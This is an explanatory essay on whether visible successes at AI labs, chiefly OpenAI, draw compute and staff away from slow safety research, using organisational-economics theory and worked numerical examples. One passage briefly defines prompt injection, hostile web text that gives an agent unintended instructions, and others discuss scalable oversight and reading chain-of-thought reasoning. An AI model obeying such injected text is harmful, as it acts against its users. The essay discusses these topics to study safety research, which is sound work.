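# How visible successes inside AI labs decide which research survives, and what this does to slow safety work

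## What a showcase win is and how AI labs divide their resources

Frontier labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable general AI models, have more research ideas than they have computing power to test. Their leaders' choices among these ideas (internal allocation, for short) determine which lines of research grow and which stop. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made one such choice in 2026 when it cancelled its video generator, Sora. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the reasoning to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. The company's top two priorities among possible applications were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems for its user, and it did not expect to have enough computing power even for those. Sora also belonged to a different branch of the technology from the GPT language models, and Brockman thought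 it very hard to pursue both branches at once. OpenAI kept image generation because it was built on the GPT models, and continued some Sora research for use in robotics.

Safety research draws on the same resources as a lab's other projects. It aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not, and it can take years to learn whether some of this work was worth doing. People disagree about whether such slow work loses resources each time another project succeeds in public.

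### Results, visibility and revenue

A showcase win is a success that people outside the team can see and understand at once, such as beating a champion, releasing a popular product or solving a famous problem. It has up to three parts, which often don't occur together: the result itself, its visibility and the revenue it may bring.

ChatGPT shows how much a result's visibility can differ from its technical merit. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and that it was obvious to him from the first conversation that it would change the world. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November with the older, weaker GPT-3.5. The company had been paying some 200 people to test ChatGPT and released it mainly to get its servers ready for GPT-4. ChatGPT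 became the most famous product in the field during the months when GPT-4, the greater technical achievement, was still out of public view.

A showcase win is also distinct from revenue. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's lab DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol before a worldwide audience, but there was no product to sell. The match did bring people into the field. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, was a trader at the time and had read no AI research. In a podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said he started studying AI because of the match.

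Brockman has said that a striking result changes priorities. He told Kantrowitz about a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, then gave it to an OpenAI model and got a solution 12 hours later. On seeing something like that, Brockman said, "you have to double down, you have to triple down". He was an executive defending a decision already made, so this is weak evidence that the physics result itself led OpenAI to reallocate any chips. Sora also complicates his claim, because anyone could immediately see and understand a generated video, yet Sora lost out to work that better fitted the company's main line of work.

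### What the labs ration, and who decides

AI labs ration compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs), staff, and leaders' attention. Compute seems to cause the most friction. Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI has been short of it for years and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation". Daily work now uses a good deal of compute too. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day running AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as coding on their own. At that rate, a researcher would spend more than $150,000 over 250 working days.

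Even Nvidia, which designs many of these chips, has to ration them. Goldman (2026) described research teams inside the company competing for scarce GPUs, including the team behind Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of AI models. Bryan Catanzaro, one of Nemotron's leaders, presented the work as a matter of Nvidia's future, saying, "This isn't a science project." That is a strong argument in a budget meeting, but a team whose results nobody can judge for years will find it harder to make.

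Staff are scarce as well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 500 people in research and about 300 projects, or fewer than two people per project, and rivals were trying to hire them away. Chen told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of the chief research officer's direct reports. Labs also reassign the staff they have. Brockman told Stratechery that as OpenAI's models became good at finding security holes, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems.

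Leaders' attention is harder to measure, but Chen's account gives some idea of it. Every one to two months, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of the roughly 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They then communicate the priorities in words and through the compute each project gets. Chen added that researchers are creative about backroom deals for GPUs. Spending an hour on every project would take 300 hours, so the two leaders must rely heavily on summaries and managers' judgement. A result that a busy person can grasp in a minute probably has an advantage in this ranking. Chen did not say this, and instead stressed keeping the company's core roadmap in view.

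This ranking covers research only. Products and research share the same pool of chips, and Brockman said in 2025 that top management decides how much goes to each. A hit product can therefore take chips away from research even as it brings in revenue. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which Brockman said that demand for products like image generation was making it hard to invest in research.

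By June 2026 the leaders had become more directive. Chen told Latent Space in an interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), that OpenAI now ties perhaps three to five bets from each research organisation to its main roadmap and gives them large blocks of compute. Managers also get a flexible pool to allocate as they like, and all other research depends on their discretion. Chen said OpenAI organises its research around three areas: pre-training, which gives a model its general knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason with that knowledge; and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend) combined with post-training, the last stage of shaping its behaviour. If each area counts as one organisation, the company has nine to fifteen main bets.

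Concentrated power of this kind can also protect an unproven idea. When some people at OpenAI wanted to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, colleagues asked why anyone would bother when the existing method worked so well. Chen credits Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the conviction that started the project, which led to the model o1. The project also had a regular measure of progress, an advantage that much safety research lacks. The team tracked its models on programming contests, where Chen watched them rise from the level of an average competitor to above his own.

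### Fast, slow and operational safety work

Some safety research has a score of this sort. Prompt injection is an attack in which hostile text, on a web page for instance, gives an AI agent instructions that its user never intended. When Kantrowitz asked whether AI progress could go wrong, Brockman named the defence against this attack. Engineers can count how many attacks get through, and customers will hesitate to connect an agent to their email until the number is low. Training a model to follow its users' intentions more faithfully also brings quick results, since people notice the difference in the next release. Both kinds of work produce safety and commercial benefits together, within months.

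Slow safety research differs from other work in how long it takes and, more importantly, in when anyone can judge its value. One example is scalable oversight, the search for ways to check AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to inspect unaided. TBPN Digest's *Greg Brockman traces OpenAI's journey from GPT-1 to GPT-5* (2025) lists it among Brockman's research priorities and mentions programs of 10,000 lines. A checking method that does well on such a program today may still fail on a system more capable than its overseers, and nobody can test this until that system exists. OpenAI once had a team for this problem, called Superalignment. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI announced the team, it admitted it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI.

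The same digest lists chain-of-thought interpretability, the study of the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This research includes both quick and slow work. Reading the reasoning can expose a bad plan right away, but finding out whether written reasoning will remain a reliable guide to what later models do is slow. A lab could fund the quick work generously while neglecting the slow work. When slow safety research succeeds, the only outcome may be a harm that did not happen, which is difficult to compare with a visible win such as beating a champion.

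Safety operations are a separate kind of work. They are the day-to-day protection of current models, such as monitoring, filters and tests before release, and they use methods that research has already produced. A growing company needs more of them whatever happens to its research, because it has more users to protect and more models to test. A lab could therefore greatly increase its spending on safety while its slow research shrank. Brockman told Stratechery that in making Astra, the model OpenAI announced in September 2026, "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". He gave no figure, and the remark could cover all three kinds of work.

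### What outsiders can see

Little of this is public. A list of funded projects would show competitors where a lab is heading, and Brockman would not discuss even the architecture of Astra. Any figure also goes out of date quickly, because besides the ranking every month or two, OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, Fortune reported in 2024. Chen told Core Memory that the most difficult calls concern "a project that we just can't fund right now". These refusals are the hardest part for outsiders to see, because a project that never starts produces no paper or product.

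The limited evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the matter. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, left in January 2026 and gave an exit interview within days (Core Memory, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, 2026). A Financial Times report, which appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, drew on ten current and former employees for a wider account of the company's shift towards ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits. Several people close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Tworek wanted to work on models that keep learning from new data, and people close to the dispute said that the leadership refused requests for more compute and staff.

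The report also says that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising, a kind of judgement a chief scientist has to make. Tworek's case also doesn't fit neatly with the idea that researchers who produce a success get whatever they want, since the reasoning models he worked on were among the company's largest successes. Chen rejected the report's general picture and said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's compute. Both accounts may be true. If "foundational research" includes long-range experiments on language models, it can take most of the compute while researchers with other ideas get almost none. Neither account gives a separate figure for safety.

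Company disclosures are more exact, though the company chooses what to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use AI agents, in detail that Fortune called unusually granular, and states that people still set the research priorities. Spending on agents per researcher gives some indication of how people work, but it doesn't show which projects went without resources. Securities filings, which companies make when they sell shares to the public, deserve more trust because false statements in them carry legal penalties, but they usually give research spending as a single company-wide total.

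The evidence is thin, and people hold quite different views of the same labs. One view is that wins crowd out slow safety work, because each visible success draws compute, staff and attention, and research with nothing to show loses the most. Another is that moving resources to what has worked is sound management, and that projects that lose out have usually earned less support. A third is that wins support safety research by bringing in money and talent that a less successful lab would not have. A fourth is that safety research would struggle for resources even in a lab that had never had a win, because labs are racing one another and the benefits of safety research come late.

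## The case that visible wins crowd out slow safety research

People who think visible wins crowd out slow safety research argue that this can happen even when every manager in a lab cares about safety and has a sensible reason for each decision. A visible win gives leaders clear, early evidence for one line of work, while a slow project's results are still only promised, so leaders who follow the evidence will repeatedly favour the winning line. Most of the theory behind this argument predates modern AI and comes from research on ordinary companies.

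### The success trap

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the Stanford organisation theorist James March drew the basic distinction between "exploration", the search for new possibilities, and "exploitation", the refinement and use of familiar ones. An organisation needs both, and both draw on the same people and money. One that only explores runs experiments but rarely benefits from them, while one that only exploits can get stuck permanently with a mediocre method.

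Exploitation has an advantage over exploration, whose results come later, are less certain and harder to interpret, and often benefit some other part of the organisation. A company that learns from experience therefore learns mainly about its existing methods, and as it gets better at them, it gains more from using them again. March pointed out that a company can become so skilled at an inferior activity that it excludes a superior one in which it has little practice. An AI lab that has spent years on its language models is in this position when someone proposes a different design, because the first results will probably look poor beside those of a method the whole company has been tuning.

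In *The Myopia of Learning* (1993), Levinthal and March called this pattern the success trap. As an organisation gets better at an activity, it gives up more results for every hour it spends on anything else, so exploration looks increasingly foolish. Rapid turnover among decision makers makes the trap worse, because people who expect to move on soon give little weight to distant returns. Levinthal and March also described a failure trap, in which an organisation keeps dropping new ideas for newer ones before it has had enough practice to make them work. They thought the success trap was more common.

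The argument so far applies to any slow research, including a search for better chips or a new training method, but Levinthal and March also gave two arguments that bear on safety. One concerns rare disasters. People who work in nuclear safety almost never experience a major accident, so they are likely to overestimate their ability to prevent one. An AI lab that releases one model after another without a catastrophe could make the same mistake. Each uneventful release would make its current precautions look sufficient and weaken the case for studying failures that nobody has yet seen.

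Levinthal and March also argue that organisations often need a stock of knowledge before a problem arrives: "By the time knowledge is needed, it is too late to gain it". Beforehand, however, nobody can specify exactly which knowledge will be useful. Scalable oversight fits this description closely. A lab has to start work before its systems become too capable for people to check, but at that stage it can't prove that it is working on the right method.

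Organisations also promote people whose projects went well, and some of those people were partly lucky. Levinthal and March argued that such managers tend to underestimate risks and overestimate their control over events. These managers keep their influence even after the conditions that produced their success have changed. In a lab, the leaders of a winning project may later rank everyone else's projects, and their careers will have taught them that the winning approach works.

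March's computer simulation points to another way success can narrow an organisation. He gave 50 imaginary employees beliefs about 30 facts and gave their organisation a shared set of beliefs, which he called its code. Employees gradually adopted the code's beliefs, while the code was updated to match employees who were right more often than it was. Averaged over 80 runs, the organisation ended up knowing more when employees adopted the code slowly, because the code could improve only while some people still disagreed with it. When March gave each fact a 2% chance of changing in every period, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to the level of chance. When one employee in ten was also replaced each period by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code stayed moderately accurate. March added that newcomers who already agreed with the code would help much less. A lab that has just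 had a famous win will attract many recruits who admire the approach behind it, so even rapid hiring may bring in little disagreement.

The timing of success may also matter. The modelling study *Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature* describes an "early success trap", in which early success can harm an organisation more than later success because skill at exploration takes a long time to build. The study simulated organisations, but its result is relevant to labs that became famous within their first decade.

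The same theory gives some reasons to doubt that visible wins crowd out slow safety research. Levinthal and March reported that modest success makes people cautious, while substantial success goes with somewhat more risk-taking, so a very large win could make a lab more willing to fund unusual projects. March also showed that when many organisations compete to finish first, a wide spread of possible results matters more than a good average. A lab with many competitors should therefore want some long shots. But this helps safety research less than it helps other exploration. In March's model, removing only the worst possible results lowers an organisation's chance of finishing last but doesn't raise its chance of finishing first. Much safety research aims to prevent those worst results, so a lab that cares mainly about being first could fund plenty of long shots and still neglect safety.

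### Why a bad first impression lasts

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed the hot stove effect as an alternative to the common view that organisations resist new things because of their character or dislike of risk. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. Because the cat avoids both, it never gets the information that would correct its mistake.

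The mechanism requires only some error in early judgements and a habit of continuing with whatever looks good. Suppose two projects each have a true value of 10, but an early review scores the first at 15 and the second at 5. The lab continues the first and learns over another year that it is worth 10. It stops the second and goes on believing that it was worth 5. Over many such decisions, the lab corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Risky and unfamiliar projects suffer most, because their early results vary most around their true value.

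This can happen even if a lab doesn't cancel a project. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* later extended the theory to learners who choose an option less often once they think it inferior. They gather less evidence about it, so they correct an underestimate more slowly than an overestimate. Similarly, a safety team that keeps only a few researchers and a little compute after a disappointing year produces too little to change anyone's mind about its work.

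Frequent reviews give a project more chances to look bad. OpenAI ranks its projects every one to two months, so each gets six to twelve reviews a year. If a sound project had a 5% chance of looking hopeless at each review, and one such result were enough to end it, it would have a 26% to 46% chance of ending within the year. Leaders can consider a project's earlier results and forgive a bad month, so this calculation overstates the risk for projects they know well. It is more accurate for small projects they know only from a line in a spreadsheet. Slow safety research is especially vulnerable because it may have no good early results to offset a bad impression.

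### Effort follows measurement

Even if a lab never moved chips between projects, its researchers might still drift away from slow safety work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. In their standard example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will spend more time on what the test covers and less on curiosity, creative thinking and other things the school values but can't easily score.

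Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, made this precise. In their model the employer can't observe effort directly and sees only noisy measures of results. The employee dislikes risk, so pay that depends on a noisy measure costs the employer extra. A bonus for one task also changes how much effort the employee puts into the other. If no usable measure of task 2 exists, the best bonus rate for task 1 is:

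b = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more burdensome one task becomes as the employee does more of the other. The employee's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measure of task 1.

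When both tasks compete for the same working day, C₁₂ is positive, and the top line subtracts the value of the work on task 2 that the bonus drives out. If that work is valuable enough, the best bonus falls to zero. This is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why some employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and employees who respond strongly to incentives. An employer who ignores the subtraction and rewards what is easy to measure will get more of task 1 and too little of task 2.

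AI labs reward researchers with pay, promotion, reputation and access to compute. If a lab gives these rewards for visible progress, an ambitious researcher has a reason to choose work that can be scored. OpenAI's reasoning team had contest results to show, but a researcher working on oversight of future systems has no comparable score. The same incentive exists inside a safety team, whose members can count how many prompt injections get through a defence but not how many failures of a future model they have prevented. The team's members could therefore move from slow research to work with quick results even if its budget stayed the same.

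This argument depends on strong rewards and on tasks that compete for the same person's time. Researchers who care deeply about safety may stay with slow work even when it doesn't help their careers. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer can reduce the problem by giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A separate safety team does this for individual researchers, but the leaders who divide compute between teams still have good measures of some teams' work and poor measures of others'.

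### Prevention earns no credit

Research that only prevents harm has little to show even when it succeeds. Repenning and Sterman (2001) took the title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, from an engineer at a car company who was describing this difficulty. The two management researchers had spent a decade studying why companies so often abandoned improvements that worked, using more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including cars, oil, chemicals and semiconductors.

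Repenning and Sterman's explanation starts from two ways people can raise output. They can spend more time producing, or they can spend time on maintenance, training and better methods, which makes every later hour more productive. A manager under pressure can cut the second kind of work and see production rise at once, because machines and skills take time to deteriorate. When production later falls, the manager faces a larger shortfall, pushes people harder and leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman named this cycle the capability trap.

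Managers who push for quick gains tend to learn the wrong lesson. Repenning and Sterman describe a manager who needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure to get them. The workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping maintenance and training. The manager credits the pressure with all six hours, which overstates its true effect by a factor of three. The damage from the missing maintenance appears months or years later, when nobody connects it with the original decision. Meanwhile, the company promotes people who rescue failing projects, while those who prevented trouble have no comparable success to show. Over time the rescuers fill the senior ranks and favour others like themselves.

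DuPont, the chemicals company, was in this trap in 1991. An internal comparison showed that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so machines broke down more often and mechanics spent their days on repairs. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, built a model of the problem and turned it into a game that let employees work through several years of decisions in a few hours. By the end of 1992, about 1,200 people had taken part. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Repenning and Sterman estimate that the whole company saved more than $350 million a year.

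Success then weakened the programme. A member of the team said that as soon as problems fell, the company would take people away and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cutting did reduce staff and limit the programme's expansion, and Ledet took early retirement. A prevention team can lose resources either because it has no results to show or because its results make the danger look small.

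Ledet later worked with British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, which adopted the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers had seen this pattern in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and the refinery gained about $43 million a year from a programme that cost $320,000 a year. One team also took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the wasteful burning of butane gas, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. BP announced in January 1996, before most of these gains were clear, that it meant to sell the refinery, and later said it would close it. Clark USA bought it in 1998 for $215 million and kept it running.

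These cases support the claim that organisations undervalue prevention well, but they are less useful as evidence about research, because plant maintenance resembles a lab's safety operations more than its search for new oversight methods. Some of the figures for Lima also come from people who took part in the programme, and DuPont's better-run plants may have been the first to adopt the new approach. Both companies had a large advantage over AI labs because they could count breakdowns before and after the change and compare one plant with another. A lab has no record of AI catastrophes that it could use to show that its safety research has reduced their number.

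### How small transfers add up

These pressures could delay a project that nobody decided to cancel. Suppose a lab splits 100 units of compute equally between a fast line of research and a slow one. The fast line produces a visible result in half of all quarters, and after each result the lab moves 10% of the slow line's current budget to the fast line. The slow line produces no visible result until it has used 600 unit-quarters of compute (one unit-quarter is one unit used for three months).

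If the lab left the budget alone, the slow line would finish in 12 quarters, or three years. With the transfers, its expected budget falls by 5% a quarter, from 50 units to 47.5, then about 45, and 27 after 12 quarters. By then it has used about 460 of the 600 unit-quarters it needs. On this path it finishes after about 18 quarters, a year and a half late.

The delay grows much faster than the size of the project. After n quarters the slow line has used 1,000 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) unit-quarters, which approaches 1,000 but never reaches it.

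| Compute needed, in unit-quarters | Quarters with a steady budget | Quarters with transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | about 7 |
| 600 | 12 | about 18 |
| 800 | 16 | about 31 |
| 900 | 18 | about 45 |
| More than 1,000 | More than 20 | Never |

On the average path, the transfers barely affect a short project, but a programme that needs more than 1,000 unit-quarters never finishes, even though the lab never closes it and its budget never reaches zero. In individual runs, the slow line's lifetime total varies with chance results in the fast line (standard deviation about 160 unit-quarters), so some programmes that need slightly more than 1,000 would finish and some that need less would not.

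The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on several assumptions. If the fast line had a visible result in 75% of quarters, the 600-unit programme would take about 30 quarters instead of 18. March's theory suggests that wins would become more frequent as the fast line gained compute and practice, so the delay would be longer than the table shows. If wins kept their original frequency but each moved a fixed five units instead of a tenth of what was left, the slow line would on average have no budget left after 20 quarters, having used only 525 unit-quarters, and even the 600-unit programme would fail.

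Other assumptions make the example too pessimistic. The lab's total compute stays at 100 units. If it grew by about 5.3% a quarter, or 23% a year, the slow line would keep its original 50 units even as its share shrank, though this would help less if its experiments also needed more compute as models grew. The example also moves compute in only one direction. A slow line that could show convincing partial results might win some back, and a leader who understood the project might refuse to cut it at all. With a guaranteed minimum of 30 units, a programme of 1,200 unit-quarters that would otherwise never finish would take about 37 quarters on the average path.

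Finally, the example counts every transfer as a loss and ignores what the fast line does with the extra compute. If the fast line is more valuable, the lab may be right to move resources to it. So although the calculation shows how a slow project can run out of compute, it doesn't establish that the lab should have given it more.

### Novel projects before company panels

Researchers rarely see the projects that a company turns down, which makes these theories hard to test. *Evaluating novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) uses unusually complete records from an engineering consultancy with several thousand engineers and offices in more than 40 countries. Any employee could apply for research money, and eight panels of senior managers and leading engineers decided who received it. Of all 556 applications from 2006 to 2008, the panels funded 244 in full and 186 in part, and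 gave nothing to 126. The researchers also interviewed 21 project team members and eight panel members.

To measure novelty, the team drew 574 keywords from profiles in which 3,131 employees had described their own expertise. It scored each application by the share of its possible keyword pairs that had never appeared together in those profiles. The analysis controlled for other influences on funding, such as the project's cost and length, the applicant's record and the money left in the budget.

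Panels gave the largest share of the requested money to proposals of middling novelty. Funding peaked at a novelty score of 0.256, meaning that about a quarter of a proposal's keyword pairs were new to the firm, and 39% of applications scored higher. The statistical evidence of a penalty was stronger for very novel proposals than for very familiar ones. Explaining this caution in an interview, one panel member said that some of the hardest conversations were about work that the firm didn't currently do and might never turn into a significant business.

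Panels leaned more towards familiar projects when they had more proposals to read. They considered an average of 44 at a time, and sometimes as many as 118. In the one panel for which the researchers knew the order of discussion, novel proposals did worse later in a meeting. Panels whose members had more varied expertise were more willing to fund novel work. The researchers found no support for their expectation that panels would be more open to novel ideas from applicants who worked in the same office as a panel member.

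These findings fit the argument that busy decision makers favour what they can quickly understand. OpenAI's two research leaders have about 300 projects to rank, a heavier load than most of these panels faced, and this could hurt proposals for unfamiliar safety research. But the study is only indirect evidence for the claim about AI labs. It covers one firm, and the average project funded in 2008 received less than $25,000. It measures novelty rather than slowness, and a slow project can be conventional. The researchers didn't test whether a recent success elsewhere in the firm made panels more cautious. They also couldn't see how the projects turned out, so some of the rejected novel proposals may have been bad ideas.

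### What researchers who left OpenAI have said

Three researchers made parts of this argument when they left OpenAI, though only one of them, Jan Leike, was talking about safety. Leike had led the company's alignment work and, with Ilya Sutskever, had run the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time.

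Leike's statement is the most direct expression of this view by someone with inside knowledge. Leike named what had lost priority and what had gained it, and was in a position to see the change at the lab after ChatGPT. Still, "culture and processes" covers much more than slow research, and could include tests before a release or how carefully people follow safety rules. Leike blamed products, which bring in revenue as well as attention, so the statement doesn't separate the effect of a visible win from the effect of having customers. Leike was also on one side of a dispute over resources and was bound to think that the team's work deserved more of them.

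In January 2026, after the dispute over compute and staff, Jerry Tworek complained about the state of exploratory research in general. In his exit interview with Core Memory, he said that high-risk, pioneering research had become hard to do at OpenAI as the company grew more conservative, and that the large AI companies as a whole had gone the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* lists his reasons. Researchers now earn so much that they don't want to risk their jobs, so they look for short-term wins instead of making risky bets. Labs have to show constant strength to keep their users and justify their spending on chips. Fixed teams with defined responsibilities make it hard to start projects that cross team boundaries.

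The point about pay is close to Holmström and Milgrom's model, since researchers with a lot to lose will prefer work whose results their employer can see. Tworek's account also explains how caution could spread without orders from management. But much of the account concerns rivalry between labs, which might make researchers cautious even if their own lab had never had a famous success. Tworek also praised Anthropic, a rival lab, for its focus and for what it had achieved with less compute and a smaller team. A focused lab will probably turn down many exploratory projects, so the praise suggests that Tworek didn't think every such refusal was a mistake.

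Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, left in April 2026, a month after OpenAI gave up on the product. Peters, in *OpenAI’s former Sora boss is leaving*, quotes a farewell note in which Peebles warned against the temptation to "mode collapse to the most important thing". In machine learning, mode collapse means that a model keeps producing a few kinds of output and loses the variety in its training data. Peebles wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", by which he meant keeping up a variety of research. His argument is close to March's argument for exploration and is not specifically about safety. He also did not accuse OpenAI of narrowing its research in this way. He thanked the company's leaders for letting the team pursue ideas away from the main roadmap, credited Sam Altman, the chief executive, with understanding the need for variety, and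 said that Sora could not have happened anywhere else.

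## The case for moving resources to what has worked

A lab with a fixed amount of compute can give chips to one project only by keeping them from another. Tworek and Peebles described what a lab can lose by concentrating on a few lines of work, but spreading chips widely slows the lab's best projects. The argument for concentration comes mainly from financial economics, where researchers have studied how companies divide money among their divisions.

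### Why ranking projects creates value

*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) compares a company's headquarters with a bank. Headquarters controls all its projects and can shift funds between them, which Stein called winner-picking. A bank can choose whether to lend to a project, but it has no right to take money from one borrower and give it to another. In Stein's model, winner-picking can make a company more valuable even when headquarters can't raise extra money from outside. OpenAI is in a similar position because of its long-standing shortage of compute.

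Managers don't have to be selfless to move resources to the best projects. Scharfstein and Stein explain in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000) that a chief executive who enjoys running a large company may spend too much in total. Once the total is fixed, however, the executive has a reason to back the best projects, because they make the company more valuable. Scharfstein and Stein allow an exception for pet projects, which give the executive unusual personal satisfaction. A lab leader whose reputation rests on a particular method might well treat work on that method as a pet project.

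Winner-picking means backing the best prospects rather than rewarding past success. *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a 2010 survey of 115 finance chiefs at diversified European companies, asked how often they moved money from high-earning divisions to lower-earning ones with strong opportunities. By that standard, a lab that spends its chatbot revenue on an unproven idea is also picking winners. A visible success should count only as evidence of what the next unit of compute will produce. It is often good evidence, because a method that has just worked may have further to go, but managers can give the past too much weight. *Looking Backward Instead Of Forward* reports that business units' performance against their targets affects how efficiently companies allocate capital, even though the decision should depend on future returns.

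Stein's model also implies that winner-picking may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects. One plausible reason is that leaders who misjudge a whole field can still rank the projects within it correctly. Suppose a lab's leaders overrate every language-model project by 50%. Two projects worth 10 and 8 would look worth 15 and 12, so the leaders would still rank them in the right order. But a safety project worth 11, which they judge accurately, would come last even though it is the best of the three. Focus therefore helps leaders compare similar projects, but it may not help them compare those projects with one of a different kind.

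Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein argue that central control makes it easier to redeploy the assets of failing projects but reduces managers' incentive to be enterprising. Brusco and Panunzi argue that winner-picking weakens managers' effort. A manager who builds something good may see headquarters spend the proceeds elsewhere. Similarly, a researcher who expects to lose compute at the next review has little reason to start a three-year project.

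### An example with two projects

Suppose a lab can fund only one of two projects, A and B. Each has an equal chance of being worth 0 or 10, independently of the other. A lab that chooses blindly gets 5 on average. Now suppose its leaders can see A's worth in advance but not B's, as they might if A builds on a recent visible success and B is slow safety research. They fund A if it is worth 10 and B otherwise. Half the time they get 10, and the other half they get 5 on average, for an overall average of 7.5.

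Seeing B's worth as well wouldn't help the lab. It would then get 10 unless both projects were bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so its average would again be 7.5. When A is good, B can't be better, and when A is worth nothing, the lab loses nothing by trying B.

The lab funds B half the time, even though nobody can tell beforehand whether B is any good. So ranking projects by visible results doesn't by itself prevent an unproven line of research from getting funded. B's chances depend on how often A gives poor results. If A were good nine times in ten, the lab would fund B only one time in ten, but it would be right to choose A the other nine times.

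Suppose instead that A's bad outcome is worth 3, since a disappointing version of a proven method may still improve a product. Suppose also that the lab captures only 40% of B's value, because most of the benefit of preventing an AI accident goes to people outside the lab. B is still worth 5 on average to the world, but only 2 to the lab. Since A always brings the lab at least 3, the lab never funds B.

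| Projects whose worth leaders can see | A's bad outcome | Share of B's value the lab captures | How often the lab funds B | Average value to the lab | Average value to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | 100% | Half the time | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A only | 3 | 100% | Half the time | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| A only | 0 | 40% | Half the time | 6 | 7.5 |
| A only | 3 | 40% | Never | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| A and B | 3 | 40% | A quarter of the time | 6.75 | 8.25 |

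The table assumes that the lab captures all of A's value and that A harms nobody. Neither change alone stops the lab from funding B. With a bad outcome of 3, the lab would need to capture more than 60% of B's value to prefer B to a disappointing A. In the fourth row, the lab ranks the projects correctly by its own returns, but those returns leave out most of B's value.

The last row shows that better evidence could partly solve this problem. If leaders could see that B was good, they would expect 4 from it and choose it over a disappointing A. But the lab gains only 0.25 from this evidence, while the world gains 1.75. A lab that considers only its own returns will therefore spend too little to find out which slow projects are good.

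Delay can further reduce B's value to the lab. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority Within Firms*, another survey of executives, found that most companies divide funds using net present value (future income, marked down for the time it takes to arrive), the timing of a project's cash flows, the division manager's reputation and senior managers' "gut feel". At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payoff of 10 that arrives in ten years is worth about 3.9 today. A manager's reputation could help an unproven project if the manager had succeeded before, but people rarely build a reputation by preventing problems.

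### Evidence that companies spread money too evenly

Much of the evidence from large companies suggests that strong divisions often subsidise weak ones, a pattern economists call corporate socialism. There would be a good case for restraint in funding successes if companies instead concentrated their money too much.

Scharfstein and Stein base their explanation on the need to keep managers from leaving. In their model, each division's manager can spend time running the division or improving their own job prospects elsewhere, for instance by accepting needless speaking engagements. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting it, so the chief executive is more likely to have to offer that manager something extra to stay. Shareholders would prefer the extra to be cash, but the executive would rather keep the cash for other uses and offer a larger investment budget, since the investment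 money has to go to some division anyway.

An efficient company would divide its budget so that the last dollar earned the same return in each division. In the model, the gap between the strong and the weak division's returns can instead grow as large as:

R₁ / R₂ = 1 + γ/φ

A division's manager enjoys a share of its output as a personal benefit, and the chief executive also has a share. If the two shares are equal, the executive would still leave an extra dollar in the weak division even when it could earn twice as much in the strong one. The waste is greatest when the divisions differ widely and the executive has little personal stake in the company's value.

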